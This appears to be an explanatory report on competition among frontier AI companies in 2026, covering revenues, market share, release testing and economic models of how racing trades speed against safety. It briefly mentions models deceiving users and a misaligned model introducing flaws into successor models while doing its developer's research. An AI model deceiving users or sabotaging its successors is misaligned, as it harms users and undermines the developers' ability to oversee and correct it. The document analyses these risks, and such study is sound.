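# Corporate AI races: how profit expectations and claims of a lead affect speed and safety

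## What AI companies are competing for

A handful of companies compete to build and sell the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. These models are the trained software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and behind agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time. The competition becomes a race when rewards depend on arriving before rivals, so that each firm's speed changes what the others gain from being fast. The prize is the customers, revenue, higher valuation, cheaper capital and recruits that the leader stands to gain. The lead is the actual or perceived gap in capability between the top firm and the next.

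The pace also matters to people outside these companies. A model that drafts contracts and fixes software can also help a criminal break into a hospital's network, and companies need time to check for such abilities before they sell the model.

### The competitors and their money

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, took in about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, took in $10 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). The two firms have historically counted revenue differently, so the gap is approximate.

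Private investors funded Anthropic's growth until the company went public in November 2026. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) reads its share prospectus as showing that it had raised $141 billion by October and still held $131 billion of it. OpenAI remains private and depends far more on its backers. Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* that its third-quarter operating loss was $10.9 billion, which exceeded its revenue. OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in February, though it now earns most of its revenue from businesses.

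Google and Meta can pay for models out of older businesses, mainly advertising. Google also designs its own AI chips and owns the cloud service, phones and search engine that distribute its Gemini models. The finance writer Pejic (2026) stresses this advantage in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*. Meta has a weaker position in the market for models. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and maker of Grok, now belongs to SpaceX, which has public shareholders and a rocket and satellite business behind it. SpaceX's AI segment earned $7.56 billion in revenue in the third quarter, up from $813 million a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026). Much of that has little to do with Grok. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) also lists computing leases and the acquisition of the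 coding tool Cursor.

Chinese developers compete on price. Moonshot (Kimi), DeepSeek, Zhipu (GLM) and Alibaba (Qwen) release many of their models as open models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. According to *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026), an article in a Chinese business newspaper, these four companies together receive about 89% of what American enterprises spend on open models. The article puts Kimi's share at 61% and that of Meta's Llama at 7%.

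The American companies are also one another's suppliers and customers. Anthropic has promised to buy computing from both SpaceX and Alphabet, Google's parent. Alphabet therefore earns something when Claude sells, even if its own Gemini loses the customer. Meta has been among Anthropic's largest customers, though it wants to use Claude less as it develops its own models, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026).

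Who is ahead depends on the measure. Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026) estimates each AI company's share of enterprise spending on application programming interfaces (APIs), which businesses use to build models into their own software. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic. Pejic also points out that API spending excludes much of Google's business AI, which comes bundled with its office and cloud products. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, counts how many American businesses on the expense platform Ramp pay each AI company. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, reports a small survey in which 162 enterprises named their main platform for building agents.

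| Company | Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | Enterprise API spending (Menlo Ventures) | Businesses paying, October (Kharazian) | Main agent platform, August (Marshall) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | about $17 billion | 55% | 44.8% | 11% |
| OpenAI | $10 billion | 31% | 40.6% | 33% |
| Google | bundled with other products | 9% | – | 24% |
| SpaceX (xAI) | $7.6 billion, with computing leases | – | 6.3% | – |

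A company that wants to call itself the leader can usually find a measure that supports the claim. Anthropic ranks first in three columns and last among the three companies listed in the fourth. ChatGPT still dominates among consumers, although Pejic sees its lead shrinking fast.

### From research to release

A frontier model begins as research, in which engineers try changes in method on small models and keep what works. They then train the model on thousands of chips for weeks or months, first on huge quantities of text, code and images, then on human ratings and on tasks whose answers a computer can check. Before release, the company runs safety tests for dangerous abilities, misuse and unintended behaviour such as deceiving the user. It then releases the model to everyone or to selected users outside the company. The model earns money from customers only after release, through subscriptions,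 advertisements or fees per token (a word fragment, the unit in which developers measure a model's input and output).

Most of the computing bill comes before a model goes on sale. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and future models, compared with $2.4 billion on serving customers (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). By the time a model reaches its final tests, the company has already paid for it without earning any revenue from it.

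A company can save time at every stage, but some ways of doing so can harm other people much more than others. Buying more chips shortens research and training, and so does giving work to the models. Anthropic told investors that Claude writes a growing share of the company's code and does more and more of its research, including safety research. Delegating this work adds a risk, because a misaligned model (one that doesn't behave as its makers intended) could introduce flaws into its successors.

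A company can speed up testing by hiring more people or by starting on unfinished versions while training continues. It can also release to a small group first and keep testing while the first revenue comes in, or it can test less. Testing is especially vulnerable to cuts because it comes near the end. If training runs late and the launch date doesn't move, less time is left for testing.

*Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) describes how Anthropic reviews its models before release. Before each release, a team analyses abilities that could help cyberattackers. Depending on the results, the company may delay the model, restrict access to it or keep it from general use. Anthropic's safety policy is a published set of rules on which tests and safeguards must come before further development or release. Under this policy, the chief executive and a designated safety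 officer make the final decision on whether the risk assessments are adequate. In some cases the board and an outside trust must also approve.

Sharma, who sits on an international committee for AI standards, suggests that before approving a launch, boards ask their finance chief to estimate the cost of a 90-day delay. The loss would be well below 90 days of revenue, since the older models keep selling, but the delay would put growth at risk. Anthropic's revenue rose by about 47%, or somewhat more than $5 billion, from the second quarter to the third, and an unknown part of that increase came from new models. Any customers who left during the delay and did not return would add to the loss.

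### The prize, and how long a lead lasts

AI companies have the most reason to hurry if customers stay with whoever wins them first. Some investors believe large companies do stay. They told Reuters in September 2026 that Anthropic was fairly safe from OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, because replacing an established supplier takes a long time. Marshall's survey gives this some support. Of 75 enterprises that had OpenAI's agent tools somewhere in their systems, 52 had made them their main platform, compared with 17 of 45 for Anthropic's equivalent. Moving a main platform means rebuilding whatever runs on it.

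Yet a good deal of evidence suggests that customers can switch easily. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from enterprises that pay by use, and many contracts let them cut back or leave with little or no notice, though Anthropic has been offering discounts to customers who sign for several years with a minimum spend. Many businesses also keep two suppliers. In Kharazian's data, 56.8% of businesses pay for some AI, 44.8% pay Anthropic and 40.6% pay OpenAI, so at least 28.6% must pay both. These are at least half of all paying businesses, and for them switching can be as simple as sending the next task to the other account.

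Enterprise customers and developers have shifted their spending between AI companies quickly. Google's share of enterprise API spending fell from 21% to 9% in a year, according to Menlo. Astra went on sale on September 3, 2026, and within about two weeks it made up about 13% of the enterprise AI spending that Ramp tracks, compared with 8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable. On OpenRouter, a service that lets developers choose among hundreds of models, spending on OpenAI's models passed spending on Anthropic's for the first time in more than two and a half years. Developers on such a service are the easiest customers to lose, so the OpenRouter figure overstates how fast a bank would switch. Still, customers' habit of staying with one provider looks too weak to support the investors' argument.

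Investors who spoke to Reuters expected the lead to change hands repeatedly among Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others, which would make any advantage short-lived. Deedy Das, a partner at Menlo, says that most of the spending goes to the strongest models but that no company's lead is permanent. Forecasts of which companies will stay ahead differ. In November Kharazian expected a three-way contest among OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, while in December Pejic expected a two-way contest between Anthropic and Google.

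A short lead can still be worth a lot because falling behind is expensive. Open models account for 19% of the tokens that American enterprises use but only 4% of the spending. They average $0.13 per million tokens, against about $0.70 for closed models, and both open-model prices and the market average have been falling. A company whose model is no longer among the best moves toward the low-priced end of that market. Losing a few customers can also matter a lot, since 1% of businesses supply 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic earn in Kharazian's data. Most of these businesses are technology, finance and technical firms backed by venture capital, which are likely to notice a better model.

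Revenue then pays for the next model. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent the equivalent of about 60% of its revenue on research computing. It has also committed to buying hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of computing in coming years, and it must pay for much of this even if demand falls short. The company told investors that it must expand revenue rapidly to meet these commitments. Mowshowitz sees a more ambitious motive in the same filing. On his reading, Anthropic's plan centers on using AI to improve AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. If this approach works, a small lead could widen by itself, and 2026 sales would be a poor measure of what the companies stand to gain.

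Expectations of future profits let AI companies raise money now. Anthropic's shares went on sale at a price that valued the company at $1.5 trillion, roughly 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. OpenAI's latest private round values it at $1.25 trillion, about 31 times its revenue. These valuations only make sense if buyers expect much larger profits later, and Anthropic projects revenue of $190 billion to $200 billion for 2028. Pejic regards access to capital as a major defence against competitors. A high valuation lets a company raise a given sum by selling a smaller stake, but it also makes the company sensitive to any news that it has fallen behind.

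Companies also compete for researchers, and a reputation for safety can help them recruit. Fortune reported in December 2026 that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asks new hires to tell rival companies why they turned them down, hoping the companies will grow sick of hearing it.

### Who bears the harm

Suppose a company can release a model now or spend another month testing it. Releasing now brings in $1 billion of extra profit. The skipped tests would have caught a weakness that helps criminals break into hospitals, and the expected damage (the damage multiplied by its probability) is $3 billion. If the company expects to lose $300 million from lawsuits and departing customers, it still gains $700 million by releasing early, while hospitals and patients bear the other $2.7 billion of the damage.

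Economists call that $2.7 billion an externality, meaning a cost or benefit of a firm's decision that falls on others and so does not enter its profit. Customers who get the model a month sooner may also gain more than they pay for it. If those gains came to over $2 billion, the early release would be good for society as a whole even in this example, but the company's profit would be the same whether or not the gains were that large.

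Several forces make a company pay for some of the harm it causes. Liability is the most direct, since a court can order the company to pay for damage. But no company can pay more than its assets and insurance cover. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic warns investors the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Liability therefore works better for moderate harms than for very large ones.

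Carelessness can damage a company's reputation and lose it customers, if they hear about it and object. Restraint can also hurt a company's reputation. Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, after which the government told its agencies to stop using the company's technology and designated it a supply-chain risk. Anthropic now warns that the dispute may lead other customers to delay purchases or avoid its products. Regulation can require tests or impose fines, and has the advantage of binding every competitor in a country at once.

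Employees can object, or leave and say why. The website The State of AI describes one, Coxon, who joined Anthropic for its safety reputation and later said its safety work was sincere but hard to protect when competitors are moving.

A company can also limit its own pursuit of profit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which the law requires to balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose. A trust whose members have no financial stake elects most of the board. Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and he doubts that it works as a safety body at all.

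### Three questions for the cases

A launch date that moved because of something a competitor did is better evidence that rivalry makes companies develop and release models faster than a quick succession of models is. The quick succession proves little by itself, because better chips and methods would speed things up even for a monopolist.

A company that claims to be ahead might push its rivals to move even faster, or it might convince them that they have lost and should spend their money elsewhere.

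Speed alone does not show whether profit expectations or claims of a lead make a company give less weight to public risk when it decides on a release. One company might bring a launch forward by a month and pay for twice as many testers, while another might take its time and hardly test at all.

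## Models of how a race affects speed and safety

The economic theory of races began with patents. The first company to make an invention gets the patent and the others get nothing, so each company's spending lowers what its rivals can expect to earn from theirs. In Loury's early model (1979), each company decides once how much to invest. In later models, by Fudenberg, Gilbert, Stiglitz and Tirole (1983) and Harris and Vickers (1985, 1987), companies watch each other's progress and respond. A company may hurry to get in before a rival, jump past the leader, or give up because it is too far behind. The race slows when a rival gives up, which is one reason a company might want to look unbeatable. Models of AI races add a danger that all the competitors share. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) point out in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* that research never creates such a danger in the earlier models.

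### Cutting precautions to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has an ability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability equal to the winner's s, and otherwise causes a disaster.

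Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a losing team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. For companies, enmity depends largely on how much of the prize the winner keeps, and e rises toward 1 as that share grows.

Suppose no team knows anyone's ability, including its own. All n teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth se, so the team gains εse/μ. But it also causes a disaster more often in the cases where it would have won anyway, and so loses ε/n. Teams stop lowering their safety when the gain equals the loss, at s = μ/(en). The chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least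 en.

When each team knows only its own ability, weaker teams take more risk. When everyone's ability is public, the strongest team always wins. It sets its safety at Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up, because at that level the runner-up no longer gains by cutting precautions to overtake it. If Δ is at least e, the leader can choose complete safety and still win. If the two teams are almost equal in ability, the winner takes hardly any precautions.

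The formulas give the following chances of disaster when μ = 2, so that ability varies twice as widely as safety.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any ability | Each team knows its own | All abilities are public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In every row of the table, the race gets more dangerous as teams know more. But when enmity is low and ability counts for little, private knowledge can be riskier than public knowledge. With two teams, enmity e = 0.5 and ability weight μ = 0.5, the risk is 78% if each team knows only its own ability, 67% if everything is public and 50% if teams know nobody's ability, including their own. Extra teams can also lower the risk if each knows only its own ability and ability counts for a lot, because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team seldom wins against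 many others.

The model by Armstrong and colleagues leaves out much of how companies compete. Teams choose once, simultaneously, and can't react to each other or make a deal. They can learn how capable a rival is, but not how careful it is being. Still, the case where capabilities are public implies that a claimed lead makes the leader safer if it is large and everyone believes it, while news that the gap is small makes the winner more reckless. Unlike in some models in the next section, teams in this one can't decide what to reveal.

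Sharing the prize has the same effect as reducing enmity. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add a promise by every competitor to give away part of any enormous profit. Suppose the winner must donate half, and the companies consider the donation 40% as bad as a disaster. Their formula then multiplies enmity by 0.625, so an enmity of 0.8 acts like 0.5. A leader with Δ = 0.4 raises its safety from 50% to 80%. Bova and colleagues find that companies have most to gain from such a pledge when the race is most dangerous. They also warn that a company that makes enough profit to owe the money might be powerful enough to avoid paying.

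In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model companies racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities. Each company divides a limited budget between speed and safety instead of choosing a safety level directly. In their model, spreading the same total resources over more companies shifts spending toward speed and makes AGI more dangerous when it arrives. Above a critical market size, companies race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. Giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it raises the danger at arrival on one side of that critical size and lowers it on the other.

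### When racing pays more than pacing

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* models two companies that can react to each other at any time. At every moment, each chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing). A company's capability is the total of its past speeds, so it never falls. A safety threshold, which represents progress in safety research and in society's preparations, rises at a constant rate g that is less than 1.

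In the model, there is no risk of disaster while the more capable company is at or below the capability threshold. Above it, disaster occurs at a hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that it happens given that it hasn't happened yet. This rate may increase with the distance above the threshold. The risk depends only on the leader's capability, so a trailing company doesn't add to it.

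A company's profit rises by α for each unit of its own capability and falls by a smaller amount, β, for each unit of its rival's. If both companies race, each company's profit grows by α − β a year. If both pace, which means advancing at exactly g to stay on the threshold, it grows by g(α − β) a year. A disaster permanently ends both companies' profits. The companies discount future profit at a rate r, and development costs nothing.

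Suppose, using invented numbers, that α = 0.16, β = 0.06, r = 0.15 and g = 0.5, and that the hazard is a constant λ a year anywhere above the threshold. Both companies start at the threshold. Pacing forever is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)) = 1/0.10 = 10 times current annual profit to each company. Racing forever is worth 1/(r − (α − β) + λ) times current annual profit, which at a hazard of 3% a year is 1/0.08 = 12.5. Racing is therefore worth more to both companies, even though ten years of it carry a 26% chance of disaster.

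Racing pays more than pacing whenever λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), which is 5% a year in the example. Below that cutoff, an agreement to pace forever can't last, because either company would do better by racing alone. Its rival can at best keep up, so the company that breaks the agreement faces the same danger as if both had raced and earns at least as much.

Fudenberg and Koh find a higher cutoff at (1 − g)α, or 8% in the example, above which racing forever can no longer be sustained either. The two cutoffs differ because a company loses less growth when both slow down than when it slows down alone. When both companies drop from full speed to g, each loses (1 − g)(α − β) of growth, because its rival's slowdown offsets part of the loss. A leader that slows while its rival keeps racing loses (1 − g)α, so it slows only if the hazard it avoids is larger than that.

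| Hazard a year | Value of racing | Value of pacing | Chance of disaster in ten years of racing | What can last as an equilibrium |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3% | 12.5 | 10 | 26% | Racing |
| 7% | 8.3 | 10 | 50% | Racing or pacing |
| 10% | 6.7 | 10 | 63% | Pacing |

A pair of strategies is an equilibrium if neither company would gain by changing its own strategy alone. At 7%, both companies would prefer pacing, but each does best by racing if it expects the other to race. When the two are level, a company that slows down alone loses ground without improving safety, because the hazard then depends on its rival's capability. A company that is slightly ahead can gain a short safe period by letting the other catch up. In one case that Fudenberg and Koh work through, this leaves it about 1.5% worse off than racing immediately.

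The top row of the table assumes that companies respond only to their current positions, not to past behaviour. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, even when companies can reward or punish past behaviour, perpetual racing is the only outcome if r + λ also exceeds (α² + β²)/(α − β). This threshold is 29% in the example, where r + λ is 18%. So a 3% hazard rules out pacing forever, but might not rule out every temporary slowdown.

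Companies are therefore less likely to hold back when the danger is mild than when it is severe. A company that expects a 10% chance of ruin every year has good reason to wait for safety research, while one that expects 3% would rather take the growth. Faster safety progress also encourages restraint, because a company gives up less by waiting. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 2% and 3.2%, and at a 3% hazard pacing is worth 14.3, compared with 12.5 for racing. The companies may still race if each expects the other to. If capability is already far above the threshold, they race even under the strategies that otherwise lead to pacing, because safety would take too long to catch up.

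Both companies in this calculation count only their own lost profit, so the size of other people's losses doesn't affect their choice. Fudenberg and Koh note in a footnote that pacing would be easier to sustain if the companies took social losses into account. At a 3% hazard, the two companies together gain five times one company's current annual profit by racing. A disaster that cost other people more than thirty times that annual profit would outweigh the gain. This threshold assumes that other people's losses are discounted at the companies' 15% rate, and it leaves out what customers gain from faster progress. A lower discount rate would reduce the threshold.

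### What rivals can see

AI companies usually use models internally before anyone outside sees them. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a company's progress becomes visible, earns money and creates risk only when the company deploys the model, L years later. A company that has promised to pace can race in secret for those L years. By the time its rival notices, the company has a lead of L(1 − g), which the rival can never close if both then race.

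Pacing can survive secret progress if the penalty, an open race, follows soon enough. With the numbers above and a hazard of 5.5% a year, pacing holds only if secret progress is discovered within about 1.8 years. At 7%, the companies can tolerate about ten years of secrecy because an open race would be more dangerous, so both have more to lose. Below the lower cutoff, pacing fails even if secret progress is discovered immediately, while at or above the upper cutoff it holds regardless of the delay. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could benefit from showing their internal progress to an outside evaluator such as METR, which tests AI models.

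This finding concerns a different kind of information from Armstrong and colleagues' finding, though it looks like the reverse. Their teams learn who is strong but cannot respond to each other's conduct. Here, a company learns whether its rival has kept to the slower pace and can race if it hasn't. Openness about behaviour can therefore support restraint even if openness about ability makes a close race more dangerous. Rivals can learn about a company's ability from a benchmark score published at launch, but little about what the company is doing internally.

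Seeing a rival's behaviour doesn't always help, though. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies companies that can stop developing but can't start again. If each company sees at once when the other stops, both stop by a definite point. If they find out too slowly, racing forever becomes an equilibrium and disaster is certain, because a company that stops can't count on its rival stopping soon enough.

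In an extension of the model, each company suspects that the other may never stop, whatever the danger. With little trust, both race until disaster comes. With a lot of trust, the chance that two sensible companies race forever becomes very small. At moderate levels of trust, faster detection can at first make matters worse, because a company that can quickly confirm that its rival has stopped may prefer to wait for that confirmation. If both wait, neither stops. Detection has to become faster still before stopping first is safe again.

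### How much of the speed comes from the contest

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race among three companies and gives results in months and percentages. The race starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses what share of its computing to spend on making models more capable. A fixed 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. Danger rises with capability and with the speed of change, while safety research builds up knowledge that makes each later stage less dangerous. Delay therefore allows more time to build that knowledge, but it also means more months with a dangerous model in use.

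Gan compares racing with a common rule that sets the same research share for every company to maximise their joint payoff. The period lasts 69 months under the common rule, compared with 18 under racing.

| Case | Share of computing spent on research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three companies, prize unaffected by speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
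| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two companies racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Four or five companies racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

Under the common rule, research nearly stops. It still finishes because Gan assumes the company's computing power doubles every six months. After 69 months, that computing power has grown nearly 3,000-fold, so 0.06% of it is more than the company's entire supply at the start.

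Racing companies go faster partly because they are competing for a prize. Arriving a month earlier improves a company's own odds of winning, although some company will win whatever the pace. Companies also go faster because of a hazard externality. A catastrophe would destroy all three companies' stakes, but each company counts only its own, which is a third of the harm its speed does to the industry.

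Gan measures both effects by how much a month of delay must reduce cumulative hazard before a company accepts it. Cumulative hazard is the hazard rate added up over the whole period. Under the common rule, a reduction of 0.0025 is enough to make up for getting the payoff a month later. A racing company requires about 0.083, because the hazard externality adds 0.005 and the contest adds 0.075.

The contest's share of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule depends on whether Gan removes the contest or the hazard externality first. Removing the contest first cuts the risk from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap. Removing the hazard externality first cuts the risk to 33%, and the contest accounts for the remaining 39% of the gap. The contest's average share across the two orders is 65%. The two forces reinforce each other because a company that ignores two thirds of the danger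 will accept three times as much of it for any gain from speed. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the contest's average share drops to 44%, and the hazard externality accounts for more of the gap.

If the total hazard at a given speed doesn't depend on the number of companies, each company races harder when there are more of them, because it has more rivals to take the prize from and bears a smaller fraction of the danger. If every additional company brings its own hazard, each may do less research, but the total risk still rises with the number of companies in all the cases Gan calculates, from one company to five.

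The risk falls only a little if one company slows down alone. If one of the three slows to the 0.06% set by the common rule, the others slow from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. That is about 27% of the reduction the rule would bring if it bound all three. Putting more computing into safety without limiting speed also has a partial effect. If every company devotes 25% of its computing to safety, they all race harder, and the risk falls only to about 54%. Gan therefore expects that the White House accord of September 2026, which provides for safety audits but does not limit speed, will not slow the race.

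Open publication works much better in the model. If every company immediately published its findings on capability, none could get ahead, and the contest would disappear. Each company's research would also advance all the others, so each company would have to weigh the whole danger against its own gain. The companies would then slow to the pace of the common rule. Real publication is late and incomplete, as Gan acknowledges, and foreign rivals can read it too. The open models that Chinese developers release fall far short of this ideal, since a company can publish a finished model while keeping its next one private.

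The precision of these figures is misleading. The 18 months and the 75% are inputs, which Gan takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing companies spend half their computing on research, and sets the strength of the contest to produce that result. The contest's large role is partly a result of that choice, because discounting and the hazard externality can't explain the assumed speed. The 69 months is an output, but it depends on how much a month of safety research reduces danger. Gan sets that reduction to fit another judgement from the same scenario, that a strict safety regime would cut the risk to 40%. If time brought no safety knowledge, companies wouldn't slow down at all, whether they were racing or following a common rule.

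The fit fails when the full-speed period is shorter than about 13 months, because no strength of contest then makes companies choose the 50% share. It also fails when the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5% to 10%. Those estimates don't assume a full-speed race, so they aren't directly comparable, but someone who accepts them might not be able to use this calibration. Companies may still race when the fit fails. With a nine-month period, for example, keeping the original strength of contest produces a faster race.

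The more useful result may be that the speed depends heavily on the prize. In Gan's baseline, a one-year head start has moderate value. A company a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of winning, compared with a third if all three are level. Halving the strength of the contest lengthens the period from 18 months to about 29 and lowers the risk from 75% to 49%. Speed and risk therefore depend heavily on how long customers stay with a leader.

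### Waiting for a rival to go first

Competition can also make companies too slow. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two companies that can each release a product now or test it first and release it later. Nobody knows at first whether the products are safe. A safe product earns a profit, while an unsafe one causes damage, and the company pays for part of it. Release reveals whether a product is safe, and the company withdraws it if it isn't. Internal testing catches an unsafe product only some of the time. Because the products are similar, one company's experience is evidence about the other's risk.

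The company that releases first keeps more than half of the market when the other follows, which can lead both to release too early. Suppose testing is perfect, so early release teaches the companies nothing they couldn't learn by waiting. Let a safe product earn a monopoly profit of 1 in each period, and let an unsafe one cost its maker 1. If a product has a 55% chance of being unsafe, a lone company that releases now loses 0.10 on average. The companies' combined profit would be highest if both waited.

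Suppose the correlation between the two companies' risks is 0.5. If the first company to release keeps 90% of the market, its early start is later worth 0.13, which exceeds the early loss of 0.10, so both companies release immediately. If the first company keeps 70%, the advantage is about 0.065. Each company then waits if it expects its rival to wait and releases if it expects its rival to release, because two companies that release together split the early loss. When both release because each expects the other to, Choi and colleagues call the outcome a race to the bottom driven by fear of missing out. If the first company keeps 60%, the advantage is about 0.03, and both companies wait regardless of what they expect each other to do.

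Imperfect tests give companies a reason to delay release. If the products are very similar, a company can let its rival release first and learn from the result without taking the risk itself. When both companies do this, neither releases, even when the two would earn more if one did. Choi and colleagues find this excessive waiting where testing is poor and the danger is fairly high. As the danger rises in their main calculations, companies first release too early, then wait too long, and finally wait when waiting is the right choice.

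When products are similar, a company can learn more from its rival's experience, which encourages waiting. But similarity also makes it more likely that if one product is safe, both are. The companies would then share the market later, which makes an early start more valuable. Better testing doesn't reliably prevent early release either, because it leaves a company with less to learn from its rival's release and so less reason to let the rival go first.

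Companies may wait too long to release a new kind of product whose faults show up quickly in use, such as an agent that sometimes deletes files. This requires a rival's mistake to be visible, informative and survivable. A company learns nothing useful by waiting if the first mistake ends the industry, as it does in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Choi and colleagues also leave out spending on safety and treat the companies as equals, so they can't show whether a company that hurries its release makes up for it with more testers.

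### Prizes, shared harm and liability

The results of all these models depend heavily on how large and lasting the prize is. Armstrong and colleagues assume a single winner. Gan assumes that half of what is at stake goes to one company, and Choi and colleagues assume that the first company keeps a larger share for as long as its product is safe. Business customers moved their spending quickly in 2026, which suggests a weaker advantage than these models assume, at least for ordinary sales. A single winner becomes more plausible if AI that improves AI lets a small lead widen by itself.

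Most of the models understate everyday risks because they assume that a disaster harms all the competitors. In the models by Armstrong, Gan, and Fudenberg and Koh, a disaster ruins every company, and fear of that ruin makes the companies careful. But if criminals used an AI model to break into a hospital, the AI industry would survive. When the harm falls entirely on outsiders, the companies count no hazard, and in the worked example racing is worth 20 to them and pacing 10. A failure that ruined only the company responsible would make companies more careful than shared ruin does, because that company would bear the whole loss.

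In Fudenberg and Koh's model, safety progresses at a rate that the companies can't influence, and Gan's model fixes the effort they put into safety. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), another model of a two-player race, also takes the rate of safety learning as given and the same for both players. These models leave out real companies' decisions about how much safety research to do. A racing company might use its higher revenue to fund more safety research, or might take researchers away from it to meet a deadline.

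Only Choi and colleagues calculate how much a company should be liable for. In their model, a company without competitors should pay the damage divided by 1 + C, where C is the customers' gain for every dollar of the company's profit. In the earlier hospital example, the company gains $1 billion from hurrying. Suppose customers gain $2 billion, so that the total benefit equals the $3 billion of expected harm. C is then 2, and the company should pay a third of the damage, or $1 billion on average. With that payment, neither the company nor society as a whole gains or loses from hurrying. Making the company pay for all the damage would deter it from some releases that do more good than harm, because it doesn't receive the customers' gains.

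This rule isn't enough when there are two companies, because each still wants to move first. Choi and colleagues propose weakening the first mover's advantage, for instance through public support for open models, and regulating releases directly where that fails. Liability is even less effective against the disasters in the other models. In the worked example with a 3% hazard, each company would prefer pacing only if it expected a bill of more than 15 times its current annual profit. But the whole company is worth only 12.5 times that profit at the outset, and the disaster that triggers the bill also ends its profits.

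## Why a company announces a lead, and how rivals respond

In most of the models above, companies either see each other's progress or don't, and they don't choose what to reveal. Real AI companies do choose. They publish test scores and preview unfinished products, but keep most of their research private. Economists use the term "competitive signal" for an act or statement meant to change beliefs about a company's position. The signal can be true, exaggerated or false.

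### Five audiences for one claim

A company that says it is ahead wants rivals to conclude that catching up would cost more than it is worth. It wants investors to expect large profits and so pay more for its shares. It also wants customers to believe that its product will stay among the best, so that they sign now or wait for it instead of buying from someone else.

Recruits want to work where the most interesting research happens. Ju (2025), in *Caught up in the AI rat race*, cites earlier work which found that companies under technological pressure publish more in their job advertisements about the skills they need. Rivals can read the advertisements too, but the companies accept this to find specialists.

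A single message works less well with governments, because a company may want different things from them. Ju suggests that leading companies may exaggerate their AI abilities to steer industry standards toward what they do well. A company that wants public contracts also has reason to look strong. But a company that wants to avoid a rule that would slow it down may prefer to say that foreign competitors are close behind, and one that fears a monopoly case would rather appear to face strong competition.

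A public claim reaches all of these audiences at once, so a company can't easily tell investors that its lead is wide and regulators that it is narrow. The audiences also have to believe the claim. Anyone can boast, so they give more weight to a costly signal, one that a weaker company would lose too much by copying. Letting customers try the product is one such signal, because a weak product would embarrass its maker. Holding back a model that the company could sell may be another, as the later case of Claude Mythos Preview illustrates.

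### Showing a rival your results

The classic reason to reveal progress is to make a competitor give up. Gill's *Strategic Disclosure of Intermediate Research Results* (working paper 2004, journal article 2008) models a company that gets halfway through a research project before its only rival does. The company's halfway result is a random number x between 0 and 1. It can then drop the project or pay a cost c to finish it. A finished product is worth (1 + x)/2 on average. A company keeps all of its product's value if it alone finishes, but only a fraction α if both do.

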